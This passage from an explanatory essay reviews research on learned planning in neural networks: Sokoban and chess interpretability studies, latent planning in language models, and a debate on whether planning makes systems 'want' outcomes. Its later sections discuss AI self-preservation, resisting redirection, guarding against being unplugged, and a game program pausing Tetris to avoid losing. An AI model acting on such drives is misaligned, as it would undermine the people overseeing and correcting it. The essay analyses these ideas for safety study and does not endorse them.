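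In a comment on the post, the AI researcher John Wentworth objected to its definition of search as comparing many candidates. He uses the word for any general method of solving a wide range of problems. He says people solve hard problems mostly by breaking them into parts and using analogies, and try out few complete solutions. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters for weak planners. A planner that looks two steps ahead may compare only four sequences, whereas the chess engines the post refers to consider tens of thousands of positions before each move.

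A related objection is that search applies the same evaluation to one candidate after another, while many networks use each weight only once in producing an output. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished post, argues that such a network would need a separate copy of the evaluator for each round of evaluation, and that gradient descent is unlikely to build several matching copies. The post acknowledges that recurrent networks are different. They run the same weights repeatedly and carry information from one run to the next, which Hubinger and colleagues also thought would make search easier to learn.

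Others argue that training usually gives feedback over short periods, and that rules simpler than long-term planning tend to be enough to do well. For example, a network rewarded for each box it puts away might learn to push the nearest box to the nearest space. This objection is strong only for tasks where such rules work and don't regularly lead to disaster.

### How training differs from evolution

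Gradient descent may shape networks differently from the way natural selection shaped animals. Selection acts on genes, which specify the structure of a brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and suggest that it favours compact mechanisms such as search. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so the pressure towards such mechanisms is weaker. Genes also build neurons that fire repeatedly, which makes repetitive processes easy to evolve.

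Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, emphasises that what animals learn is lost when they die. The animals of one generation perform many billions of steps of learning between them, but the next generation inherits only a slight shift in the balance of traits. In a network, each adjustment builds directly on the previous ones, so training can refine a complicated skill that no genome could store.

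Energy also matters less, because a network of fixed size performs the same number of operations whether it plans or not. A weak planner therefore only has to be better than other uses of the same computation. But gradient descent, like selection, can't favour a change whose benefit appears only many changes later.

### What an agent must know to reach distant goals

A network could behave flexibly without planning, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, it can't do so without a world model.

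The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can reach every state from any other. The agent can see which state it is in and has at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and does not change over time. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, such as "reach the store, then the workshop", or a choice between several such sequences. The *goal depth*, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

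For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 80% as often as a perfect agent would. The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent works inside or how it learned.

An observer can then work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices, much as one can work out a gambler's beliefs from their bets. Suppose a stiff door opens on an unknown share of pushes. The agent will push it 100 times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most 30 times or that it opens more than 30 times. If the door opens half the time, a competent agent chooses the second. The observer then raises the threshold until the agent changes its choice, which should happen near 50.

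Richens and colleagues show that if the true probability of some result is *P*, this kind of questioning yields an estimate whose error is at most:

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent and an event with a probability of 50%, the limit on the estimate's error is 0.5 at a goal depth of 3, which allows any estimate from 0 to 1. The limit falls to 0.1 at a depth of 51 and to 0.05 at a depth of 201, so halving it takes about four times the depth. An agent that is only half as good as a perfect one needs a depth of 101 to reach 0.1. Rare events matter less, and even a perfect agent with a goal depth of 51 need not know that an event with a 1% chance can happen, because its estimate could be wrong by 2 percentage points.

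This fits the idea that planning develops gradually, because the required world model improves smoothly as goals become more distant. Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random wandering in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the researchers still recovered fairly accurate models from them. The models' average error fell with goal depth at about the rate in the formula. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random, and shows that less versatile agents also contain a model.

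Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices by such an agent place no useful limit on any of the probabilities. The agent only has to know which action is best, and left is better than right whether the chances of success are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. The exception depends on how distant the agent's goals are, not on how far it looks ahead. A rat that predicts one step and relies on stored values for the rest can still pursue a distant goal, so the theorem could apply to it.

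The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan. The driver who memorised 380 routes has enough information to draw the whole street map but never searches it for a route. Researchers have to examine a network's internal workings to find out whether it searches.

### A network that plans where to push boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small grid with walls and has to get each one onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a careless early move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Pushing the nearest box to the nearest target is often a mistake.

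*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that learned Sokoban over 250 million moves. Its training is called "model-free" because the network was given no world model or search program. The network has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and keeps a small set of numbers for every square of the board. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced this type of network in 2019 and found that it solved more puzzles if it had to wait before moving, which suggested planning but didn't prove it.

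Bush and colleagues looked for plans using *probes*, simple formulas that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. Both were much more accurate than similar probes that were given only the board, so the network had already computed much of what it was going to do. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

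The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met. Computer scientists call this two-way search, and it is efficient because each half covers only part of the distance. The network worked on several boxes at once. In one puzzle, it first planned a short route along a corridor, where the box would have shut the player out, and then replaced it with a longer route that worked. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a game, the network found a way round. When they removed a wall to open a short cut, the network sometimes took it and sometimes kept its old plan.

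A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing the plans changed the moves. They built 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which a box could be pushed along either. The network normally chose the short path, so they altered its internal activity to represent a plan that avoided the short path and began with a step along the long one. Depending on which layer they changed, the player took the long path in 90% to 99% of its puzzles, and the box did so in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size produced the long path in 28% to 34% of the player puzzles and 4% to 32% of the box puzzles. The puzzles were simple and specially designed, but the results show that the plans help to determine the moves.

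Extra time improved the network's plans. In another 200 puzzles, the player started near a box and a target at the entrance to a corridor. The obvious push would have blocked the corridor and kept the player from reaching another box at the far end. The network solved none of these puzzles when it had to move at once, but it solved most of them when the researchers made it wait a few steps first.

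### When planning appeared

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million, a fifth of its training. Most of the improvement in the internal plans came early in this period, and the network also learned early to refine them while it waited. The probes kept improving slightly for the rest of training.

The network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once its plans were fairly well formed. Rougher plans could have improved its ordinary moves before then, but the study didn't measure that benefit separately.

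Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network and found a similar pattern in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Most of the benefit from waiting appeared within the first 70 million moves. The benefit then grew slightly on hard puzzles, levelling off at about 200 million moves. It slowly declined on medium puzzles, perhaps because the network became better at taking time when necessary.

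The network could gain time to plan by walking in circles. Every step lost it 0.1 points, yet it sometimes returned to the same square without touching a box. Most of these detours began in the first five steps of a puzzle, when the network's plan was worse than usual for that stage, and the plan improved faster during them. Forcing the network to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. In another version of the training, standing still lost fewer points than moving, and the network often stood still instead. So the network had learned through gradient descent to get more computation when it was useful, even though the computation for each move was fixed.

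### The planning mechanism

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds its plans. The network's activity is arranged in layers called channels, each with one number for every square. Many channels stand for a direction. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will later move right.

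Small groups of weights copy this activity from each square to the next in the same direction, which is where a push would take the box. Other weights let a route turn a corner. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it so that another route can replace it. If two routes would send a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

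When the researchers repeatedly wiped the memory of the 59 channels that carry routes, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while wiping 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3%. The researchers also manually made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, which let a network trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares solve a board of 40 by 40.

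The 2024 study tentatively concluded that this didn't count as search, because the researchers found no sign that the network compared the values of several plans. The later study found two routes present at the same time and a mechanism that chose between them. It also found parts of a world model, in the weights that represent where a push leads. The outcome evaluator is crude. It favours routes that connect a box to a target and doesn't measure their length, although short routes usually win because they connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. By the definitions used here it is a narrow planner, and whether it has goals is a separate question.

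The mechanism also suggests how planning could develop in small steps. A network that can extend a route by one square can extend it by ten by repeating the same operation. Some boxes start next to their targets and others far away, so each increase in range would make a few more puzzles solvable. This history is plausible, but the saved copies of the network show only that plans became more accurate, not which of these weights developed first.

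The network's design probably helped it learn to plan. It is recurrent, its activity has the same layout as the board, and it applies the same weights to every square, so it can test many routes at once without a separate set of weights for each. This largely avoids the objection about repetition. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network that isn't recurrent, and preliminary evidence in a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

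### Chess without a search program

Researchers can also look for planning in Leela Chess Zero, a chess network with a different design. It runs each of its 15 layers once per move, so it can't repeat a computation by running the same layer again. Leela normally works with a search program that explores possible games, but the network can also choose moves without it.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues gave the first evidence that the network looks ahead by itself. They used puzzles with one clearly best line of play and focused on the third move, which is the player's second. In one experiment, they ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the activity for a single square from the second run into the first. Copying the activity for the square where the third move would land greatly weakened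 the network's preference for the right first move. They also found a connection that carried information from that square to the square where the first move would land, and a probe could predict the third move from the network's activity.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It considers alternative lines as well as the best one. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position, as it does with people.

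These results count against the guess in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that a network of this type would not be searching when it played alone. Hubinger and colleagues had thought that a network able to play chess well by itself would plausibly have to learn something like search. But Leela is weaker evidence than the Sokoban network about whether networks rewarded only for results learn to plan. It trained on games it had played against itself with the search program, and learned to choose moves by imitating how often the program explored each one, whereas the Sokoban network was rewarded only with points.

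Without the search program, the network still plays well. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) estimates its strength at 2,268 on the Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much. On the website Lichess, its rating was between 2,099 and 2,306, depending on how much time the players had. It also solved 88.6% of 10,000 puzzles. The researchers could read off which move the network favoured after each layer. After 12 of the 15 layers, its strength was only 1,117. After 14 it was 1,670, and the last layer added about 600 points.

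The last layer also introduced errors. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests for look-ahead on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found it working normally. The probe could still predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate, and half of those needed only two moves from the player, so a shallow but reliable planner would have solved that half.

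Most of the forgotten solutions involved sacrificing a piece, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that a learned general preference for safe moves was overriding what the look-ahead had found. When they altered the network's activity so that the opponent's threats mattered less, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Its success rate on the ordinary puzzle collection rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it failed some puzzles it had solved before.

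The training method would not have rewarded this caution. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search program from training on the forgotten puzzles, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its exploration to the right move. Such positions probably never came up in training, so the network had little chance to correct the mistake. Its caution persists even where planning has found a better move, much as an overtrained rat's habit does.

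## Does unwritten planning in language models grow with size?

The Sokoban network learned to plan in a game where planning earned it points. A language model mostly learns to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. It then writes one token at a time. It could do this by improvising, but some text is hard to improvise. The second line of a rhyming couplet, for example, has to make sense and end with the right sound.

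Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can read their plans. *Latent planning* happens in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, and never appears in the text. To see how it develops, researchers can compare models from one family that differ mainly in size, measured by the number of parameters.

### Why predicting the text is not enough

A probe can often predict from a model's activations what the model will write several words later, but this doesn't by itself show that the model is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, even though writing the next even number takes no planning.

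They also re-examined an earlier finding that probes can predict story characters before a model introduces them. They gave models the first sentences of children's stories and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. In Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, a probe of the prompt's last token predicted the animal fairly well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had stored its choice there, it should have switched to the other animal, but this happened less than 10% of the time in every model they tested. The sentences the models wrote didn't seem to prepare for a particular animal either. One described a "small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many animals.

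Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning. The first, *forward planning*, is that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. The second, *backward planning*, is that this representation also shapes the words leading up to the later word, so that it fits. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was called.

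### "A" or "an"

To test for both conditions, Hanna and Ameisen used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should complete with "an accountant". The model has to write the article first, so choosing the right one depends on a word it hasn't yet written. They tested models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family on 458 descriptions of jobs and objects. Only 105 needed "an", and a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they counted the results for each article separately.

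The researchers looked for planning using *transcoders*, separate networks that translate a model's activity into many "features". Most features are inactive at any moment, and each ideally responds to a single concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated features that make the model more likely to write "an".

| Parameters | Wrote "an" when needed | Active features for the planned noun when "an" was needed |
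|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Very few |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, and more often in the larger model | Many when the model was right, far fewer when it was wrong |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Many, whether the model was right or wrong |

A lack of knowledge only partly explains the smallest models' errors. In a similar test, the prompt described a group of animals, some of which went away. Small models could calculate that one dog remained but wrote "there are 1 dog".

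The researchers then changed the planning features to see whether they affected the choice between "a" and "an". Where a model had correctly written "an", setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. Where it had failed to do so, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which the models tended to write anyway. Multiplying randomly chosen features by five did not help.

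A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" features directly promote "an" because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again but held all the other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the original effect must pass through intermediate features, such as those for "say an".

This is some of the best evidence that planning can emerge gradually. The middle-sized models have a working connection from the noun to the article but often fail to activate the noun strongly enough. Since this partial mechanism already gives some right answers, training could reward each improvement. However, the models were trained separately, so the 14-billion-parameter model may not have passed through a stage like the 4-billion-parameter one.

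Success on one task also doesn't guarantee success on another. When the models had to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", none wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and the researchers found few planning features. They conclude that these models learn to plan piecemeal, starting where planning is common and improves their predictions most. As with animals, models may have several planning abilities instead of one that grows.

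Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn simpler ways to improve their predictions first, because backward planning needs a different mechanism for each kind of task. Ordinary training also puts little pressure on a model to plan. If it fails to predict "an", the training text supplies the right article anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own writing has to continue from its mistakes, so planning may help it more.

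### Rhymes

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires looking only one word ahead, whereas a rhyme can require planning a whole line. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known example of such planning in 2025 on Transformer Circuits Thread. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model instead called his hunger "a powerful habit", so the planned word had shaped the words before it.

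Lindsey and colleagues also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some features.

The Qwen models rarely planned this far ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 opening lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. It usually began the second line with little planning. Near the end, it used the sound of the first line's last word to choose a rhyme.

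To test for planning, the researchers suppressed features for the original rhyme and boosted features for a different one. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. Next, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and altered lines and had the model complete each while they kept promoting the new rhyme. The model was equally likely to use the new rhyme in either line, so the earlier words in the altered line led up to it no better than those in the original.

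The models showed signs of planning over shorter distances. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted features like this in ordinary stories, models sometimes wrote phrases that led up to the feature's word, such as "recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only 10% of the outputs included the word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to it.

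Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion about small models. They found evidence of both forward and backward planning in all 23 models they studied, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, though it was weaker in the smaller ones. They changed the activations at the last word of a couplet's first line to promote a different rhyme. They then removed the last word of the second line the model wrote and asked the model to complete that line without seeing the first. The new rhyme came up about as often as the original rhyme did when they left the activations unchanged.

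Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model could still see the first line, which may have hidden a weak influence from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test was more sensitive, but it may also have picked up effects of subject matter. A first line that ends in "night" is likely to be followed by a line about darkness, which could easily end in "light" without any planning.

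Maar and colleagues could also shift the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models by promoting a different answer to a question. This is consistent with the Qwen results, because a small model can respond to this intervention and still fail to choose the right article without it.

Whether a model plans depends on the task as well as the model's size. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) applied a similar two-part test to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Given the line about the carrot, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but features for "habit" affected its output only at the last word. The same model planned in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs of items by their second element, which the code refers to as number 1. A feature for that "1" was active several tokens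 before the model wrote it, and when the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket too soon and the program failed.

### Where the rhyme is stored

A model could contain information about a coming rhyme at the line break without using it there. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether this happens in 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could predict the rhyme from activations at the line break, and in the largest model of each family, they predicted it clearly better from the line break than from the next token.

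The researchers then replaced the activations at a single token with those from a similar couplet whose first line ended in, for example, "fear" instead of "fright". If the model was using the activations at that token to choose its rhyme, it should have switched to a rhyme for "fear". For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of second lines that switched.

| Model | Parameters | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
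|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 | 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 | 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model relied on the line break. About halfway through its 62 layers, control of the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break, and five small components caused most of this shift. The Llama model had more than twice as many parameters, but it took its rhyme directly from the last word. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model forms this kind of plan. Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in an older Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, which suggests that design and training matter too.

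Ma and Rui used only five pairs of couplets, but the difference between 67% and the other models' 0% to 7% is too large to be an accident of sampling. The other models may still plan, because a model that attends back to "fright" for the rhyme sound can choose words that make a rhyme easier without storing the rhyme at the line break.

### Longer plans

Stories and reasoning problems require planning over more than one line. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories of about 12 main events each. Probes could predict the type of event, such as a change in a relationship, at least four events ahead. But their advantage over predictors given just the text so far was reliable only for the next event. More distant events may be predictable simply because stories tend to follow common patterns, such as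 a quarrel leading to a reconciliation.

The researchers also adjusted the activations of one model, OLMo, throughout each story to promote or suppress social events. At the second-highest strength, this raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points or lowered it by 24. The same method didn't work in Gemma, although the probes had predicted its events well. Even in OLMo, the result doesn't show that the model normally decides events in advance, because the researchers adjusted its activations throughout the story.

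In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a probe to look for the final answer in a model's activations while it wrote out its reasoning. In one task, the model had to decide whether a certain digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list. For a model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on such tasks, the probe did little better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit, when the probe's accuracy rose above 90%. Qwen3-32B showed a similar pattern. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models look only a short way ahead, but a model can plan to count the digits without knowing the total in advance. The result is better evidence that the answer depended on the written reasoning than that the model had no plan, and it may not apply to the most capable current models.

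Planning also involves comparing alternatives, which neither of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions requires. Claude had "rabbit" and "habit" active at the same time, so it may have been choosing between them. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models finding a path held more information about correct routes they did not take than about unrelated decoys. A model trained on next-token prediction held 7.6 times as much on short problems, but only 1.45 times as much on long ones.

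Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for unchosen routes in a different set of problems and did not find them. His probe identified the right route in both versions of a problem 2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a predictor that used only the text and the model's choice. He points out that a probe's failure doesn't prove the information is absent, nor would its success prove that the model had simulated the route.

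In these experiments, the planned outcome is usually a word or an event in the model's own text. Pursuing an outcome in the world would mean acting on something outside the text, such as moving through a grid to a particular square, and adjusting when something goes wrong. The rhyming experiments give little sign of such persistence. When Lindsey and colleagues inserted "green" after a line ending in "light", Claude wrote a line ending in "green", breaking the rhyme. The navigation app similarly plans a route to whatever destination someone enters.

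## How do added planning abilities come to look like wanting?

A navigation app that finds a new route after a missed turn seems more determined to arrive than a printed list of directions, although neither cares where the driver ends up. Yudkowsky and Soares think that minds in general seem more determined as they gain planning abilities. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates this with thermostats, wasps and beavers, but these differ in many ways besides planning. Each ability's contribution is easier to see if we add the abilities one at a time to the same imaginary machine, a small robot on a tiled floor with a charging dock to the east.

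### A robot and its dock

At first the robot can only roll forwards. If someone turns it round, it rolls away from the dock just as steadily, so nobody would say it was looking for the dock.

Feedback lets the robot correct its course. Suppose the dock shines a light and the robot keeps turning towards it. If someone pushes the robot aside, it will now turn back. Some very simple animals can do this too. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) describes the sponge larva, which has only a precursor to a nervous system but swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A grain of sand might drift along the same path, and the two would behave differently only when something disturbed them.

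With only feedback, the robot could push against a chair between it and the light until its battery ran out. If it can also learn, its habit of taking that path weakens with each failure. That is enough to make its movements start to seem purposeful to an observer, who sees it drop an approach that doesn't work, as some of Fabre's wasps did.

A world model lets the robot take routes it has never tried. Chai and Railton mention robotic vacuum cleaners that learn a map of a room by wandering about. With such a map, the robot can drive to the dock without trial and error, even after someone carries it to an unfamiliar starting point.

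Where the robot goes depends on its outcome evaluator rather than its map, so many different movements can have the same explanation. One day the robot goes round a table, and another day it pushes a toy aside. These movements have little in common except that they bring it closer to the dock, so "it wants to reach the dock" predicts its behaviour better than a list of past movements would.

### A wall in the way

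Deeper search lets the robot accept a loss now for a gain later. Suppose it can move one tile in any of four directions or stay put at each step. Its evaluator counts the steps from a tile to the dock, ignoring walls, so lower scores are better. The robot compares every sequence its lookahead depth allows and scores each by its final tile. It takes the first step of the best sequence, then searches again. If several sequences tie, it chooses the one with the fewest moves and makes those moves before staying put.

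The dock is five tiles to the east. Directly in front of the robot is the middle of a wall three tiles long, so the robot has to move two tiles sideways to clear it. Its score changes as follows on the way round:

| | Start | Sideways | Sideways | East | East | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to the dock, ignoring walls | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The robot needs at least five moves to improve on its starting score. With a lookahead depth of four, the best it can reach is another tile that scores 5, so it stays where it is. With a depth of five, it sets off at once, although its first two moves take it further from the dock.

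If a wall takes *k* sideways steps to clear, those steps make the score worse by *k*. The robot needs another *k* steps to get back to its original score and one more to beat it, so it has to look 2*k* + 1 steps ahead. For walls that take one, two and three sideways steps, it has to look three, five and seven steps ahead.

Robots with the same evaluator score the dock equally highly, even if they plan to different depths. One with a depth of three stops at the three-tile wall, one with a depth of five gets round it but stops at a longer one, and one with a depth of seven gets round both. An observer who didn't know how the robots worked might see this as determination and think the third wanted the dock most. The third gets further because it searches far more sequences. With five options at each step, there are 125 sequences of three steps, 3,125 of five and 78,125 of seven.

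With a better evaluator, the robot would look just as determined while searching much less. If it counted the real number of steps round the three-tile wall, its starting tile would score 9 and the first tile sideways would score 8, so it could get past the wall by looking one step ahead. An observer can't tell from the robot's persistence alone whether it searches deeply or judges positions well.

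Subgoals make the robot get what it needs before it heads for the dock. Suppose a closed door blocks the way and opens when the robot rolls onto a button, which is six steps from both the robot and the dock. Searching the whole route at once would mean comparing about 244 million sequences, but treating the button as a subgoal allows two six-step searches with 31,250 sequences in total. The robot still needs a way to recognise that the button is worth reaching. It ignores the button if someone props the door open, but when the door is closed, an observer might think it wants the button for its own sake.

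Replanning lets the robot recover when a plan fails. Suppose a robot with a search depth of five is going round the northern end of the three-tile wall. Just after its second sideways move, someone extends that end by two tiles. If the robot stuck to its original plan, it would drive into the wall three times. Because it searches again before each move, it returns to its starting tile and goes round the southern end instead. This looks like persistence, but the robot is only repeating the same search from a new position.

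Planning may not affect behaviour this clearly in a mind that also has habits. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that training may first give an AI something like instincts and later add a planner. The planner would start out worse than the instincts at most things, so the system would learn to rely on it only occasionally. Even after the planner improved, the instincts might sometimes override it, as they do when a person on a diet eats a bag of crisps. Leela similarly favoured quiet moves over the sacrifices its look-ahead had found. Behaviour that looks like wanting may therefore lag behind planning ability, and then appear in some situations but not others.

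### Are long tasks and wanting the same thing?

AI systems in 2023 were poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing, and they showed little sign of wanting anything. In a more general argument that year, Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact.

Long tasks in the real world run into unforeseen obstacles. To finish such a task, a system has to get past each obstacle and then return to pursuing the same outcome. A system that keeps doing this wants the outcome in Soares's behavioural sense, whatever is going on inside it. In an example Soares adapted from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

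Soares argued that having an AI write a complete plan for something simpler to carry out would not avoid this, because the plan would be far too big. Suppose a research project involves 20 experiments, each with three possible results. There are almost 3.5 billion ways it could go, and a complete plan would need instructions for all of them. A scientist who interprets each result as it arrives has to deal with only 20 results, but this means something has to keep thinking during the work.

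Soares thought his main point was almost a tautology, and he was nearly right, because by "wanting" he means something close to completing difficult tasks despite surprises. For the same reason, his argument doesn't show that a system will keep pursuing the outcome after the task is over, or that it will resist someone who gives it a different task.

Critics made the same point about systems that answer questions. Such a system may be equally good at working out which action would produce the most X and which would produce the most Y. This is true even when the complete plan is long, because someone can ask the system for the next action again whenever something unexpected happens. The system would then help to complete a long task without having a lasting preference for either outcome.

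They also described a way to train such a system. An AI works towards a target six months away, and a person rates each hour of its work by how promising it looks. The AI might learn only to do what the rater will approve of, while the long-term target stays with the people running the project. Companies can similarly finish projects that take years even if some employees care only about pleasing their managers this week.

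Soares's defenders answered that the whole arrangement still steers towards the outcome, and that whether people can see and control its target is a separate question. This is a fair defence of his definition, but it leaves the claim much less alarming, because a system's wants are not much of a threat if people can redirect it by changing a sentence in its instructions.

That control may be hard to keep, however. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless taxi would be useless if its passenger had to specify every action, and that it has to avoid accidents without time to consult anyone. Training could also weaken control. If reinforcement learning rewards a model for results over long tasks, its behaviour may depend more on its weights and less on its instructions.

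Critics also asked which tasks an AI could never do without wanting something. Without an answer, the claim can't be tested, because its supporters can say that any AI that completes a longer task must have wanted to.

### The overturned chessboard

Soares used chess programs as an example of partly wantlike behaviour, because they steer towards checkmate however the opponent plays. But although a chess program plans further ahead than most people, it does nothing if its opponent overturns the board or refuses to move. Critics argued that if a chess program does want to win, knowing that a system wants something doesn't help much in predicting how it will behave outside its task, and that if the program doesn't want to win, a system can plan a long way ahead without wanting anything.

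A planner can respond only to what its world model contains. Deep Blue searched possible chess moves, so it worked around its opponent's obstacles within the game, but it couldn't predict or prevent someone overturning the table or pulling out the plug. A program with other actions available may do something its designer didn't intend, as when one game-playing program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game.

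A general AI system does have information about tables and plugs. One commenter on *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post that makes a similar objection, distinguishes programs built for chess from a chatbot like ChatGPT, which can play chess but was trained very differently. Even so, a chatbot that could work out how to protect the board wouldn't necessarily do it. If its training rewarded only good moves, it would probably just learn to make good moves.

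The chess example shows that a system needs more than planning depth to protect its chances of success. Its world model has to include the threat, it needs some action that would help, and its evaluator has to score what happens outside the game. A chess program has none of these, but a general AI agent with access to a computer may already have the first two.

### Systems that wait for a request

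AI systems usually start work only when someone gives them a task. The engineer Eric Drexler calls this "responsive agency". In his November 2025 essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, he traces the difference between AI and animals to how each came about. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and those that failed to stay alive long enough to reproduce left no descendants. Self-preservation therefore underlies everything else an animal does. AI developers select weights, network designs and training methods for how well they perform tasks, and a particular system's survival normally plays no part. Training a system to win a game, for example, doesn't train it to want to play.

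The title overstates the argument. Drexler revised and renamed the essay two months later, and the new version, *The Resource Frame* (2026), says that AI systems can behave in goal-directed ways. They may learn to do so through reinforcement learning or by imitating the people in their training text, and designers may build systems that keep a goal active. Drexler calls this "contingent agency" because it results from particular conditions and design choices. He also accepts that self-preservation and gathering resources would help a system achieve almost any lasting goal, but only if the system acts on that goal instead of just reasoning about it.

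His alternative is to divide the work. Some models would propose plans, others would assess them, people would choose, and further models would carry out limited tasks. In the robot example, one system would have the map and do the searching, while people kept control of the final score. This seems practical for a decision that takes a committee a month, but less so for a taxi in traffic. People in a hurry will also be tempted to skip the step where they choose.

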